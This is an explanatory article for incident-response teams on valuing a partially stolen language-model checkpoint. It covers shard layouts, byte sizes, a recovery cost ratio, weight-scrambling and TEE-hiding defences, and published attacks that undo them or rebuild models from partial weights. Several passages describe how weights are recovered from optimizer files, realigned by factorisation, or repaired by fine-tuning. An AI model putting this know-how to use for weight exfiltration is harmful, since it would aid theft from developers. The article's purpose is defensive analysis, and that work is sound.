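# How much a partially stolen AI model checkpoint is worth to the thief

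## What a model checkpoint contains and how it is split into files

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's state at one moment in its training. Developers save checkpoints regularly so they can restart a crashed training run, test the model during training, and copy the finished model to the machines that serve it. A large language model's checkpoint takes up hundreds of gigabytes or several terabytes, and developers split it into anywhere from a handful to several thousand files.

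An intruder who copies such a model may not get all of it, because the connection drops, a defender cuts it, or the account the intruder used can open only some folders. The developer's incident team then knows which files were copied and has to determine what the company lost. Some people think an incomplete checkpoint is worth little, others that even a part saves the thief much of the work of training, and others that its worth depends on who the thief is. To judge between these views in a particular breach, the team needs to know what the files contained, because the number of files or bytes copied doesn't directly show how much the checkpoint is worth.

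### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Its embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model replaces each token with its row, a vector that each layer then updates by adding a correction. Within a layer, the attention part brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token.

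The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, which training adjusts. Engineers use the word tensor for each named array of weights, such as a single matrix in one layer.

In 2022, a research collaboration called BigScience trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience lists 70 layers and a running vector 14,336 numbers wide, and PaddleNLP's copy of the model card lists a vocabulary of 250,680 tokens. The embedding matrix therefore has about 3.6 billion weights, or about 2% of the model. Each layer has about 2.5 billion, or 1.4%, so the 70 layers together hold nearly all of the weights.

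All seventy layers read from and write to the same running vector, and because they are trained together, they share a meaning for each direction in it. A layer taken from another model, even one of the same shape, would use those directions differently. This dependence between layers is the main reason some people think incomplete weights are worth little.

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace a layer's single feed-forward block with several parallel blocks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token. The experts usually contain most of the model's weights, though only a fraction of them run for any one token.

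### Weights, optimizer state and companion files

A finished model needs its weights, a tokenizer and a configuration. The tokenizer is the table and rules that turn text into numbered tokens and back. The configuration is a short file of settings. For BLOOM, these include the 70 layers, 112 heads and vector width given above, the method of marking word order and the type of activation function. Both the tokenizer and the configuration are tiny compared with the weights. A later section covers whether a thief can replace them.

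A checkpoint from a training run contains more than model weights. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system ByteDance uses to save its models. Each worker (one process, normally controlling one GPU) writes separate files for model weights, optimizer state and extra state. The system adds one global metadata file with the name, shape and position of every piece.

Optimizer state is the data that the training algorithm stores about each weight. The widely used Adam algorithm keeps two running averages per weight: one of the gradient, which indicates how to change the weight to reduce the model's errors, and one of the gradient squared. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes a format, part of Microsoft's open-source training library DeepSpeed, that stores three files for every parameter tensor, one for the weights and one for each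 average, all as 32-bit numbers.

The extra state includes the step number, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. ByteDance also saves the state of the data loader, the program that feeds text to the model. This includes paths to the source datasets, the ratios in which the run samples them, and a buffer of text already read but not yet used. In one configuration that Wan and colleagues measured, the loader's state was about 1 GB. These files can reveal part of the training recipe, but an incident team that looks only for weights would miss them.

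### Three ways to cut a checkpoint

Model releases usually don't split a tensor across files. The common format is safetensors, from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many openly released models. According to Hugging Face, a safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and byte position of each tensor, and the numbers follow. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that when a model needs several files, or shards, an index file lists the tensors and where each one is. Saving software normally works through the model in order, so neighbouring layers end up in the same file or in adjacent ones. If an incident team knows which files were stolen, it can use the index to identify exactly which tensors were taken.

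A safetensors file begins with a header that describes every tensor in it, so if a transfer stops after the first half of the file, the recipient can still read every tensor that lies wholly in that half. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows programs using the same property to load a single tensor, or a slice of one, without loading the rest.

Checkpoints saved during training usually split individual tensors across files. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so engineers spread it over many, and each GPU's process saves the part it holds. Under tensor parallelism, every GPU in a group keeps a block of rows or columns from each large matrix, along with full copies of some small tensors. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes the tensor on one GPU as part of a larger grid, at a stated offset. Lian and colleagues show a layout that packs a layer's four experts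 into one tensor and slices that tensor across two GPUs, so each GPU holds half of every expert.

Developers often combine tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs a run of consecutive layers. BLOOM used both, with one copy of the model spread across 48 GPUs. *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B*, by a user of the model, mayank31398, gives the layout as eight slices by six blocks of layers. A file from one of those GPUs would have held an eighth of each large matrix in about a dozen layers, or roughly 2% of the weights.

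Another way to split tensors ignores rows and columns. ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), a memory-saving method available in DeepSpeed and other libraries, divides among the GPUs data that each would otherwise store in full. In the implementations that Wan and colleagues describe, the software flattens the tensors, joins them into one long list of numbers, and gives each GPU an equal, contiguous part. In their example, a matrix of three rows and two columns is split between two workers. Each worker gets one full row and half of another, so its piece is not a rectangular block of the matrix.

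The stage of ZeRO determines how much of each tensor a ZeRO file holds. In Lian and colleagues' classification, a parameter under stages 1 and 2 most commonly belongs to a single worker, so a file of optimizer state holds a run of whole tensors, except that the first and last may be incomplete. Stage 3 splits both weights and optimizer state, so every parameter is divided into fragments across the workers.

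Not every sharded training format has these ragged pieces. PyTorch's *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022), the format built into the most widely used deep-learning library, writes at least one file per worker, and each worker saves only its own pieces. But according to Wan and colleagues, PyTorch's own sharded training system, FSDP, merges the fragments of each tensor before saving in this format. The team has to find out which software wrote the files and with what settings.

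### One file of eight

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters in 80 layers, split evenly across eight files, and a thief steals one of the files. The table ignores the embedding and output matrices.

| How the developer cut the checkpoint | What the thief has | What the thief lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole tensors in layer order | Ten complete consecutive layers | The other seventy layers, entirely |
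| Tensor parallelism, eight slices | An eighth of each large matrix in all eighty layers, and full copies of some small tensors | Seven eighths of every large matrix |
| ZeRO stage 1 or 2, optimizer files | Roughly ten layers' worth of tensors, perhaps broken at the ends, with their running averages | The rest of the model, unless another file has a full copy |
| ZeRO stage 3, optimizer files | A fragment of every tensor, with its running averages | Most of every tensor |

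In each row the thief has one eighth of the weights. A thief with ten whole layers can study them or build other layers around them. A thief with an eighth of every matrix has part of each stage of the computation, but no stage that works as trained. Similarly, a thief with seven of the eight files may be missing ten layers or an eighth of the width of every large matrix. Experiments described later show how well models still work with missing layers or missing slices.

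The exception in the ZeRO stage 1 and 2 row comes from data parallelism, where groups of GPUs train identical copies of the model on different text. Wan and colleagues note that existing checkpoint systems have the first group save the weights for all. If one GPU can hold the entire model, a single file may contain every weight, while each of the other files holds a share of the optimizer state.

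File names can mislead in the other direction too. DeepSpeed's *Model Checkpointing* documents a routine that recovers the full 32-bit weights from a ZeRO checkpoint's "optimizer states". Those files contain the master copy of the weights, the high-precision version that training updates, along with Adam's averages. A team that saw only optimizer files on the list of stolen items would be wrong to conclude that the weights were safe.

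An awkward layout does not protect a checkpoint if the thief has every piece. Developers often rearrange their own checkpoints, because a model trained on thousands of GPUs has to run on a few for testing. Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 such rearrangements on ByteDance's platform in six months, more than half of them for evaluation. ByteDance's older scripts took about ten minutes on average to prepare a checkpoint for evaluation. In Lian and colleagues' tests on three models, converting a checkpoint to their common format and then loading it took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load. These times are for operators who have every piece and the metadata that describes the pieces' positions.

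### How many bytes the weights take up

A weight in a model ready for use commonly takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One trillion weights then take 2 terabytes (TB). A training checkpoint of the same model with 32-bit weights needs 4 bytes for each weight and another 4 for each of Adam's two averages:

- weights at 32 bits: 4 TB
- Adam's two averages at 32 bits: 8 TB
- total: 12 TB

Someone who copied 2 TB, a sixth of the size of the training checkpoint, may therefore have every weight in the model. Someone who copied 8 TB may have no weights at all, if the software writes the averages to separate files as Lian and colleagues' format does. Under DeepSpeed's ZeRO files, where weights and averages travel together, one of eight files would be 1.5 TB, of which 0.5 TB is weights. (A thief can also compress weights below 16 bits each, which lowers the 2 TB figure further.)

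The sum can be checked against BLOOM. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* gives 2.3 TB for each full checkpoint and 329 GB for the 16-bit weights alone. The ratio is about one to seven because the checkpoints contained the weights twice, at 16 and at 32 bits, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter. Checkpoint size also depends on the optimizer. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) train with Muon, a newer optimizer that uses only the first of the two averages. A trillion-parameter checkpoint from such a run would be closer to 8 TB, and the 16-bit weights would equal a quarter of that size.

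Mixing decimal and binary units can distort the comparison. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters at 2 bytes each take up 352 billion bytes, which matches the published 329 GB only if a gigabyte means 2^30 bytes, as it does in many operating systems. Similarly, a complete 2 TB copy of the trillion-parameter model is listed as 1.82 TB if a terabyte means 2^40 bytes. An analyst who compares that figure from a folder listing with a decimal figure from a network log could mistake a full theft for a theft of nine tenths of the model.

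### The recovery cost ratio

Bytes and tensors describe what left. To describe what the loss is worth, one needs a measure of how much work the stolen part saves. Long and colleagues, who work at the company Pluralis Research, proposed one for a different purpose. They want strangers to train a model together over the internet, with each participant holding only a part, and they need to know how cheaply a participant who collected parts could rebuild the whole. They call their measure the excludability ratio. The name used here is the recovery cost ratio:

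recovery cost ratio = C(M′) / C(M)

M is the original model and M′ is the equally good model the thief ends up with. C(M) is the compute needed to train M from scratch, and C(M′) is the compute needed to get from the stolen material to M′. Long and colleagues let C be arithmetic operations, GPU hours or the cost of compute. "Equally good" means the two models score within a fixed tolerance on a chosen test. One of their examples is a difference of at most 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

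A ratio of 0 means the thief needs no further training, as with a full set of compatible weights, and a ratio of 1 means the stolen part saved nothing. Long and colleagues judge that anything above 0.1 is very likely still out of reach for the individuals and small coalitions they worry about. BLOOM took about 1 million compute hours on 384 GPUs, so a ratio of 0.1 would mean 100,000 hours, or about eleven days on the same machines. That is a modest expense for a state or a large company, so the threshold does not apply to every thief.

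The ratio also depends on the test and on how much performance loss is acceptable. A thief who would accept a somewhat weaker model, or one that is good at a single task, faces a lower cost than the ratio for full recovery suggests.

The ratio measures only compute, and leaves out training data, training code, the engineers' skill and the months the work takes. Long and colleagues could ignore most of these because the code and data in their proposal can be public, so anyone with enough GPUs could train the model. Commercial developers usually keep both secret, and a thief without them may find the missing part harder to rebuild than one would expect from the ratio.

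## The view that an incomplete checkpoint is worth little

Some researchers who study weight theft treat it as all or nothing. On this view, a thief who lacks some of the files, or whose pieces do not match, would spend almost as much recovering a working model as training one from scratch (a recovery cost ratio close to 1). An incident team that accepts this view can rate a breach as minor once it knows the thief lacks an essential piece.

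### Why one missing piece can ruin a model

The case rests on the way a transformer computes. If a model has S blocks of layers and X₀ is the input, the output is

F(X₀) = f_S( … f₂( f₁(X₀) ) … )

Block f₂'s only input is the output of f₁. Each direction in the running vector has the same meaning across the layers of one model. So if f₁ is missing or comes from another model, f₂ gets input it can't use, and its errors pass into every later block.

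A model differs from most things that intruders copy because part of it may be useless on its own. A thief with half of a customer database can sell those records, but one with half of a language model may be unable to produce a coherent sentence. Even a small gap may have this effect, since a slight mismatch in an early layer can corrupt the output of many intact layers after it.

### Where researchers assume it

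Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, build the view into an estimate of how likely a theft is to succeed. They imagine an intruder who already has access to a server that runs the model for customers and has to send the weights out over the network while the defender watches for signs of the attack. They assume that partial theft is far less valuable than full theft, and they offer no experiment in support. Their formula for the chance of success is

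(1 − p)^T

where p is the chance that the defender notices on any given day and T is the number of days the transfer takes. They set p at 0.1%. A transfer of 100 days then succeeds about 90% of the time, and one of 693 days about half the time. If the defender notices on the last day, the formula counts the attack as a failure, exactly as it would if the defender had noticed in the first hour.

Scoring an interrupted transfer as zero does little harm to Brown and colleagues' main argument, which is that compressing the weights shortens the transfer. But it makes the formula a poor guide for an incident team, which has to assess an interrupted transfer. They present their threat model as one possible set of assumptions, and an appendix to their paper gives a graded definition of success. Under that definition, the attacker succeeds if the rebuilt model passes a performance threshold and the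 total compute, including fine-tuning, stays below some fraction of the original training compute. This in effect limits the recovery cost ratio, and an incomplete copy could meet that limit.

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, makes the all-or-nothing view a design requirement. He proposes that strangers pool their computers to train a large model and receive, in proportion to their work, credentials that entitle the holder to use it. Anyone who extracted the model could serve it more cheaply from a central data centre, which would make the credentials worthless. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable version take more compute than training the model from scratch, which means a recovery cost ratio above 1.

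A requirement to protect a network against people who collect pieces of its weights suggests that partial weights have some value, since useless pieces would need no special protection. Long left the technical means of meeting this requirement to later work.

### Scrambling the pieces so that they fit for only a short time

The recovery cost ratio comes from that later work, a paper by Long and colleagues. It considers a participant who could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until they had held every block of layers. Long and colleagues propose to keep changing the weights, without changing what the model does, so that blocks collected at different times no longer fit together.

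The method relies on a simple fact about matrices. Let V be the last weight matrix in one block and U the first in the next. When the data pass through V and then U, the result depends only on the product VU. The software picks a random invertible matrix T and makes two replacements:

V → VT

U → T⁻¹U

The product is unchanged, because (VT)(T⁻¹U) = V(TT⁻¹)U = VU. The model's outputs therefore stay the same, even though the numbers in both matrices change.

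A small example shows what happens when the pieces don't match. Suppose V is the row (3, 1) and U is the column (2, 1), so VU = 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. If T is a quarter turn, V becomes (−1, 3) and U becomes (−1, 2), and their product is still (−1)(−1) + 3·2 = 7. A thief who has the old V and the new U gets 3·(−1) + 1·2 = −1 instead.

The software repeats this at regular intervals and discards each T after use. After two rounds, with matrices T₁ and T₂, a thief who copied V after the first round and U after the second has

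(VT₁)(T₂⁻¹T₁⁻¹U)

and needs T₂ in the middle to make the terms cancel. After many rounds the thief needs the product of all the matrices in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. The two pieces of weight do not determine it, since infinitely many candidates are consistent with them. A participant does learn the matrix for the round in which they take part, which is enough to join pieces from adjacent rounds, so the protocol makes newcomers wait two rounds before they receive a block.

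The protection is stronger for transformers. In a transformer, the running vector also travels past each layer unchanged, so the scrambling has to apply to that bypass too. Long and colleagues therefore put an extra matrix there that depends on the random matrices at both ends of the block. As a result, a thief cannot repair the boundaries one at a time and needs every block from within three consecutive rounds.

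They estimate the odds as follows. Let p be the fraction of machines the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each block, S the number of blocks and T the number of rounds. Without scrambling, the chance of collecting every block is

[1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S

and with scrambling it is roughly

(T − 2)(3pR)^S

With p = 0.1%, R = 10, S = 10 and a million rounds, all of which they consider plausible, the first expression is practically 1 and the second is about 6 in 10 billion.

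The scrambling is a small burden on the operators. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 rounds of it to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and perplexity changed by less than 0.01 with 32-bit weights. With 16-bit weights, rounding errors built up until the model was unusable, but keeping a high-precision copy on disk solved this. Scrambling the weights every 30 seconds while the model serves users adds about 3% to response time and 10% to GPU memory use.

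### What a full set of mismatched weights is worth

The most important experiment for a breach assessment simulates a thief who has collected every part of the model. Long and colleagues treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion weights, as a separate block and joined blocks from different rounds, so that adjacent layers never came from the same round. They ran the experiment once with the weights Meta released and once with a model of the same design that they had trained on FineWeb, a public collection of web text.

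The thief in this simulation holds every weight, so a file listing would have shown a complete theft. But the stitched model could not predict text. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about the same as that of a model with random weights, while Meta's original model has a perplexity of roughly 19.

They then fine-tuned the stitched models on FineWeb and compared the compute used with that of a fresh model trained on the same text. To reach a perplexity of 20, the stitched models needed at least about 60% of the fresh model's compute, a recovery cost ratio of about 0.6. The ratio rose to roughly 0.8 for the harder target of 17.

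These results come from random rotations, which turn vectors without stretching them. Matrices that also stretch made the stolen weights even less useful, and at a perplexity of 17 the thief saved almost nothing. But stretching can also damage the model the defender is training. In runs on GPT-2, an older small model, the final validation loss (the error on unseen text, where lower is better) was 3.28 without scrambling, 3.27 with rotations, 3.66 with moderate stretching and 5.09 with strong stretching. A developer who wants the protection without losing quality would use rotations, or stretching so slight that it barely differs from them, and accept the ratio that goes with them.

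Whether a ratio of 0.6 makes the checkpoint worth "little" depends on the cost of the training run and the thief's budget. If the compute for the full run costs $100 million, the thief still has to pay $60 million. No small group could raise that, but a thief who could already afford the full run would save $40 million.

### Withholding a small but essential part

An older line of work also supports this view. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim et al., 2024) proposes a way for companies to run most of a large model on cheap, insecure machines, such as customers' laptops, without giving the model away. The company keeps a small part of some weight matrices on a trusted machine and hands over the rest.

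They chose the part with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is one column times one row, and its singular value σ gives its strength. The terms run from strongest to weakest, and in the models examined the strengths fall off quickly. The trusted machine keeps the first k terms, and the insecure machine gets the sum of the rest. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, storing the first ten terms takes about 82,000 numbers, or about half a per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million.

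Refael and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. Each model had at least a few kinds of matrix where removing fewer than ten terms in a single block raised perplexity from about 10 to the thousands. They averaged these results over all of a model's blocks, and a few very sensitive blocks can dominate such an average, so the result does not show that every block is equally fragile. In another test, skipping early blocks did severe damage and skipping the last ones did less, which suggests that some blocks are more fragile than others.

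For an incident team, the more unsettling feature of the scheme is that the incomplete files look complete. The sum of the remaining terms is still a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Someone who copied it would have a file of the normal size, with every tensor present and every header correct, but the model would produce nonsense. The team could not detect the gap by counting tensors, though a developer who uses such a scheme would know about it.

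Refael and colleagues also tested whether a thief could repair an incomplete model. They withheld parts of Phi-2 in five arrangements and fine-tuned each resulting model for ten passes over Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains a small correction to each matrix. All the incomplete models started at the level of random guessing. The arrangements that put 92% to 97.5% of the computation on the insecure machine resisted repair.

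How the amount withheld affects recovery is less clear. In describing the experiment, Refael and colleagues write that repair got easier with less offloading and more exposure, but in their scheme offloading a computation exposes the weights, so less offloading should mean less exposure. In their introduction, they write instead that less offloading makes repair harder, which fits the scheme better.

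LoRA's corrections have the same mathematical form as the missing terms, a sum of a few products of a column and a row. A large enough correction could in principle fill the gap exactly, so the repair probably failed more because of the training data and the short run than because of the method. A few passes over an instruction dataset take a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training, and Refael and colleagues give no recovery cost ratio. The experiment shows that a low-budget repair failed on one small model, but not what a well-funded repair would cost.

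SLIP's security proof covers only the messages between the two machines. It shows that someone who controls the insecure machine learns nothing from those messages beyond the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, but it assumes that the leftover weights are useless. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this assumption by defining a split as safe if a thief who has the leftovers and can query the model can rebuild it no better than a thief who can only query it. For evidence that real splits are safe, it refers back to the SLIP experiments. Refael and colleagues themselves describe the existence of a safe split for every language model as a hypothesis. They also found that a split is unsafe if the trusted machine withholds only the single strongest term, because a thief can work out that term from a small number of queries.

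There appears to be no published attack on SLIP, which could mean that the split is strong or that nobody has tried hard to break it. Related schemes, which scramble weights and keep the key in a trusted execution environment (hardware whose contents the machine's owner cannot read), have proved vulnerable. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), for example, describes a successful attack on one of them.

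### A changing-weights defence that partly failed

Brown and colleagues tried a defence broadly similar to the one by Long and colleagues, following a 2023 proposal by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The server running the model changes its weights at regular intervals, so fragments leaked in different intervals do not fit together. The changes affect the attention part of each layer, where the model multiplies the running vector by a query matrix and a key matrix and compares the results to decide which other tokens matter. Only the product of the two matrices affects the comparison, so the server can rotate both in a matching way without changing any output. Brown and colleagues reasoned that a thief who collected enough jumbled fragments would end up paying the full cost of pre-training.

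They then found a way around their own defence. The product of the two matrices is the same in every interval, so a routine factorisation of it gives all the fragments a common frame of reference. This only partly undoes the scrambling, and the thief has to resolve the remaining ambiguity in each layer with further training.

The amount of training a thief needs depends on how much of the model needs repair. Brown and colleagues put one realigned layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B into the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained only the connections between the layer and the smaller model. Within tens of steps, the layer was useful again and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had recovered. When they realigned every layer and tried to relearn the whole model at once, the problem was much harder, though they give no compute figure for that attempt. They also did not test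 an approach between these two, in which a thief repairs layers one at a time with the help of the smaller model and then reassembles the large one. The training needed for a full repair could therefore lie anywhere between the two results.

The two defences' results differ partly because the defences change different parts of the model. The rotations that Brown and colleagues used stay inside the attention part of a layer and leave the running vector between layers unchanged, so a layer copied whole within one interval should work with layers copied in any other. Long and colleagues scramble the running vector, so whole layers copied in different rounds don't work together. A team whose company uses a defence of this kind needs to know which parts of the model it changes and how often.

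Brown and colleagues also tried adding noise to the weights to spoil the factorisation. The noise raised the reconstruction error by nearly 50% and lowered the MMLU score by 6%. They expect that a capable attacker could filter it out.

### How far the stitching result carries

The 60% figure is the best number available for the all-or-nothing view, but several features of the experiment limit how far it applies to other mismatched thefts.

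The model was small, with about a billion weights, and no one has published the same test on a model a hundred or a thousand times larger. The target, a perplexity of 20 on web text, was also modest. It is close to the original base model's score, but it does not measure the reasoning or tool use that post-training adds to a commercial model. The ratio rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 as the target got harder, which suggests it would be higher still for a thief who wanted to match the original fully.

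However, the ratio that Long and colleagues report may be too high. Its definition assumes the best possible attack, but the attack they measured was plain fine-tuning of all the weights together, and a better method could only lower the figure. They note that it would fall close to zero if someone recorded the running vectors for the same input in both rounds, because ordinary algebra would then give the bridge matrix directly. They judge this impractical in their network, where inputs arrive at random and the protocol can check for tampering. A developer that uses such scrambling should still treat stolen logs of a model's internal activity as part of the loss.

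The experiment also broke every boundary in the model. Someone who copied a model in three sessions, each a run of consecutive layers, would have only two bad boundaries and long stretches of layers that still fit together. Long and colleagues don't report what recovery would take in such a case. They mention that the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) was close to the low rate typical of fine-tuning when only a few boundaries were mismatched, and close to the high rate typical of training from scratch when many were. A few breaks may therefore leave most of the model's learning intact and need a much smaller repair.

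The random matrices exist to make the pieces incompatible, so few conclusions about scrambled weights apply to weights that nobody scrambled. Long and colleagues say that without this protection, someone who gathered every block of their network over time would have a working model at a ratio of essentially zero.

### Pieces copied at different times from ordinary checkpoints

Many breaches would involve no scrambling, so pieces copied on different days would fit together if they belonged to the same model. When a company serves a finished model to customers, the weights stay fixed until the company replaces the model, so a file copied in March fits exactly with one copied in June if both come from the same version. Long and colleagues call this the hardest case for a defender because the weights don't change. An incident team should add up everything taken from one version, however long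 the theft lasted.

Checkpoints from a run in progress are harder to judge, since every training step changes the weights. Long and colleagues remark that weights change drastically early in training, so pieces collected then soon go out of date, but they did not test this. Later in a run, there are good reasons to expect pieces from neighbouring steps to fit together. Each step moves the weights only slightly, and engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the steps even smaller. Ordinary training also doesn't randomly rotate the running vector between one saved copy and the next. Engineers sometimes average the weights of several late checkpoints from one run and get a model that works as well or better, which would be very unlikely if the same weight played a different role in each.

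Attacks on partly shielded models give some indirect support for the idea that pieces of checkpoints saved a few hundred steps apart could work together. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes several that match a company's scrambled weights against the public model the company started from. This matching works only if the weights stay statistically close to the public model's after fine-tuning. If a whole fine-tuning run moves weights that little, a few hundred steps late in pre-training may not move them far either. But a model made of mixed pieces might still fail, because small differences could add up over dozens of layers.

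A developer can use its own saved checkpoints to assemble the same mixture that the thief holds, such as the first half of the layers from one training step and the second half from another, and measure its perplexity. If the mixture scores close to either original, the thief has in effect a complete model. If it scores much worse, the developer can do a short fine-tuning run to estimate how much training the repair would take. Unlike the experiments on scrambled Llama weights, these tests would apply to the actual model and the actual files.

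## The view that part of a model saves a thief much of the work

Other researchers hold that a thief with a large part of a model avoids much of the cost of building it. The weights contain the results of the training compute, so someone who has most of them can keep those fixed and train only the missing ones. On this view, the recovery cost ratio drops well below 1 once the stolen part is large, and a developer should treat an incomplete theft as serious even if the copied files do not run.

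The evidence comes mostly from schemes like SLIP, which leave most of a model readable on a customer's device and hide a small part, usually in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Running a whole model inside a TEE can make it about 50 times slower. An attacker who controls the device has the readable part of the model but not the hidden part.

### Five hiding schemes and one attack

*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested five schemes of this kind on image classifiers, giving the attacker access to the public models that companies use as starting points. Designers of such schemes had overlooked this access, and had generally assumed that an attacker would learn little more from the readable part than from querying the finished model.

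In their experiments, the owner takes a public classifier and trains it further on private images. The attacker identifies and downloads that public model, then replaces its weights with the victim's wherever the victim's are readable, leaving the public weights elsewhere. The attacker then sends images to the victim, records the labels it returns, and trains the combined model on the labeled images. The number of images was below 1% of the victim's training data, or fewer than 500 for CIFAR-100, a standard set of 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

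Zhang and colleagues compared each result with two extremes. If the TEE hides nothing, the attacker has the whole victim model, while if it hides everything, the attacker starts from the unmodified public model and trains it on the same few images. Their main measure is the attacker's accuracy divided by the accuracy in the fully hidden case, averaged over three network designs and four image datasets. The last column below gives one of the twelve cases, the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-100.

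| Scheme | What the TEE hides | Average accuracy relative to the fully hidden case | Attacker's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.28 | 81.6% |
| DarkneTZ | The final classification layer | 3.92 | 70.1% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 78.0% |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest absolute values | 3.91 | 74.8% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with a secret multiplier on the others | 3.76 | 79.3% |
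| ShadowNet | The keys to a disguise that covers the large matrices | 4.28 | 78.5% |
| Full | Everything | 1.00 | 15.4% |

The paper's introduction summarises these results as 3.76 to 3.92 times the fully hidden baseline, compared with 4.24 times with nothing hidden. The averages in its results table are less favourable to the schemes, since ShadowNet did no better than no protection. The attacker used the public model to undo ShadowNet's disguise and recovered 95% of the weights.

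The averages depend heavily on how badly the attacker does when the whole model is hidden. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, that attacker scores between 45% and 49%, so the complete model is only about twice as good. On CIFAR-100 the complete model is five to seven times as good. Some individual cases also went better for the defender. With AlexNet, an older network, on the STL10 dataset, hiding a fifth of the layers held the attacker to 38%, about half of the victim's 77%.

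Most of these schemes hide very little, so the table mainly describes a thief who has nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the model the defender had to hide before the attacker did no better than with a fully hidden model. On average, it was 82% to 95% of the model's computation, depending on the scheme. When the defender hid layers starting from the input, they had to hide the entire model in 11 of the 12 cases. This is the paper's strongest support for the view that partial weights have value, because it implies that even a small readable part often gave the attacker some advantage, though it does not show that the advantage was large.

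The readable weights also helped an attacker tell whether a given image had been in the training set. With a fully hidden model, the attacker could only guess and was right half the time. With a partly readable model, the success rate was 1.16 to 1.39 times as high. An incident team that considers only the cost of rebuilding the model would miss this part of the loss.

### Why hiding a few layers protected so little

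Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the owner training the whole model on private data before choosing which part to hide. Training adjusts every weight, so whichever layers the owner hides, the readable part still contains much of what the model learned from that data. They also found no reliable way to choose a safe split in advance. To protect AlexNet by hiding its last layers, for example, an owner had to hide 100% of the computation for two of the datasets but only 39% for the others.

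Their remedy, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts of the model before training instead of after. The owner keeps a public model's weights unchanged and adds small blocks, called slices, that connect its layers. Only the slices learn from the private data. The software then removes the least important slices one by one, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The TEE runs the remaining slices and a few light operations, and the GPU runs the public part on encrypted data. The TEE did about 5% of the computation on average, and the attacker's accuracy fell to 1.23 times the baseline in which the whole model is hidden.

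Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *TEESlice*. They reported attacks on the older schemes at 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was hidden. They also reported that the remedy protects large language models too, if the private part consists of LoRA corrections.

For a model protected by TEESlice, the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of how serious the breach is. A thief who copied only the slices could attach them to the public part, which anyone can download, and have the whole model. Copying the public part would give the thief gigabytes of weights that were already available.

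### The same attack on language models

The best evidence for language models comes from *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which tested a version of the attack on five models. The largest were ChatGLM-6B and Meta's LLaMA2-7B, with about 6 and 7 billion weights. The owner had fine-tuned each model for a task. The attacker had the readable weights and about 1% of the task's labelled training data, and trained the whole model on that data. The table gives the attacker's scores for LLaMA2-7B on maths problems (GSM8k), database queries (Spider), medical questions (PubMedQA) and reading comprehension (SQuAD).

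| Hidden part | GSM8k | Spider | PubMedQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.7% | 35.8% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| First layer | 15.9% | 8.9% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Random 20% of layers | 12.6% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 25.9% |
| Last layer and output stage | 3.2% | 5.8% | 17.0% | 26.3% |
| Everything | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 4.5% |

LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, so an attacker who lacked only the first had about 97% of the weights. That attacker got 16% of the maths problems right, compared with 43% for the full model. Without the other 3% of the weights, the score fell by more than half on three of the four tasks. Even so, the attacker did far better than someone who had no weights.

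On average over the five models and their tasks, the attacker reached 1.7 to 2.2 times the fully hidden baseline, compared with 2.5 times when nothing was hidden. The gap is wider than for the image classifiers, which suggests that a small repair budget helps less with a language model. But the budget was tiny, only about 75 problems for GSM8k, or 1% of its roughly 7,500 training problems. A serious thief would have far more text and would train for much longer.

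The results also differ between models. Hiding the last layer cut LLaMA2-7B's maths score to 3%, while ChatGLM-6B's fell from 35% to 28%. An incident team should not assume that a layer matters as much in one model as it did in another.

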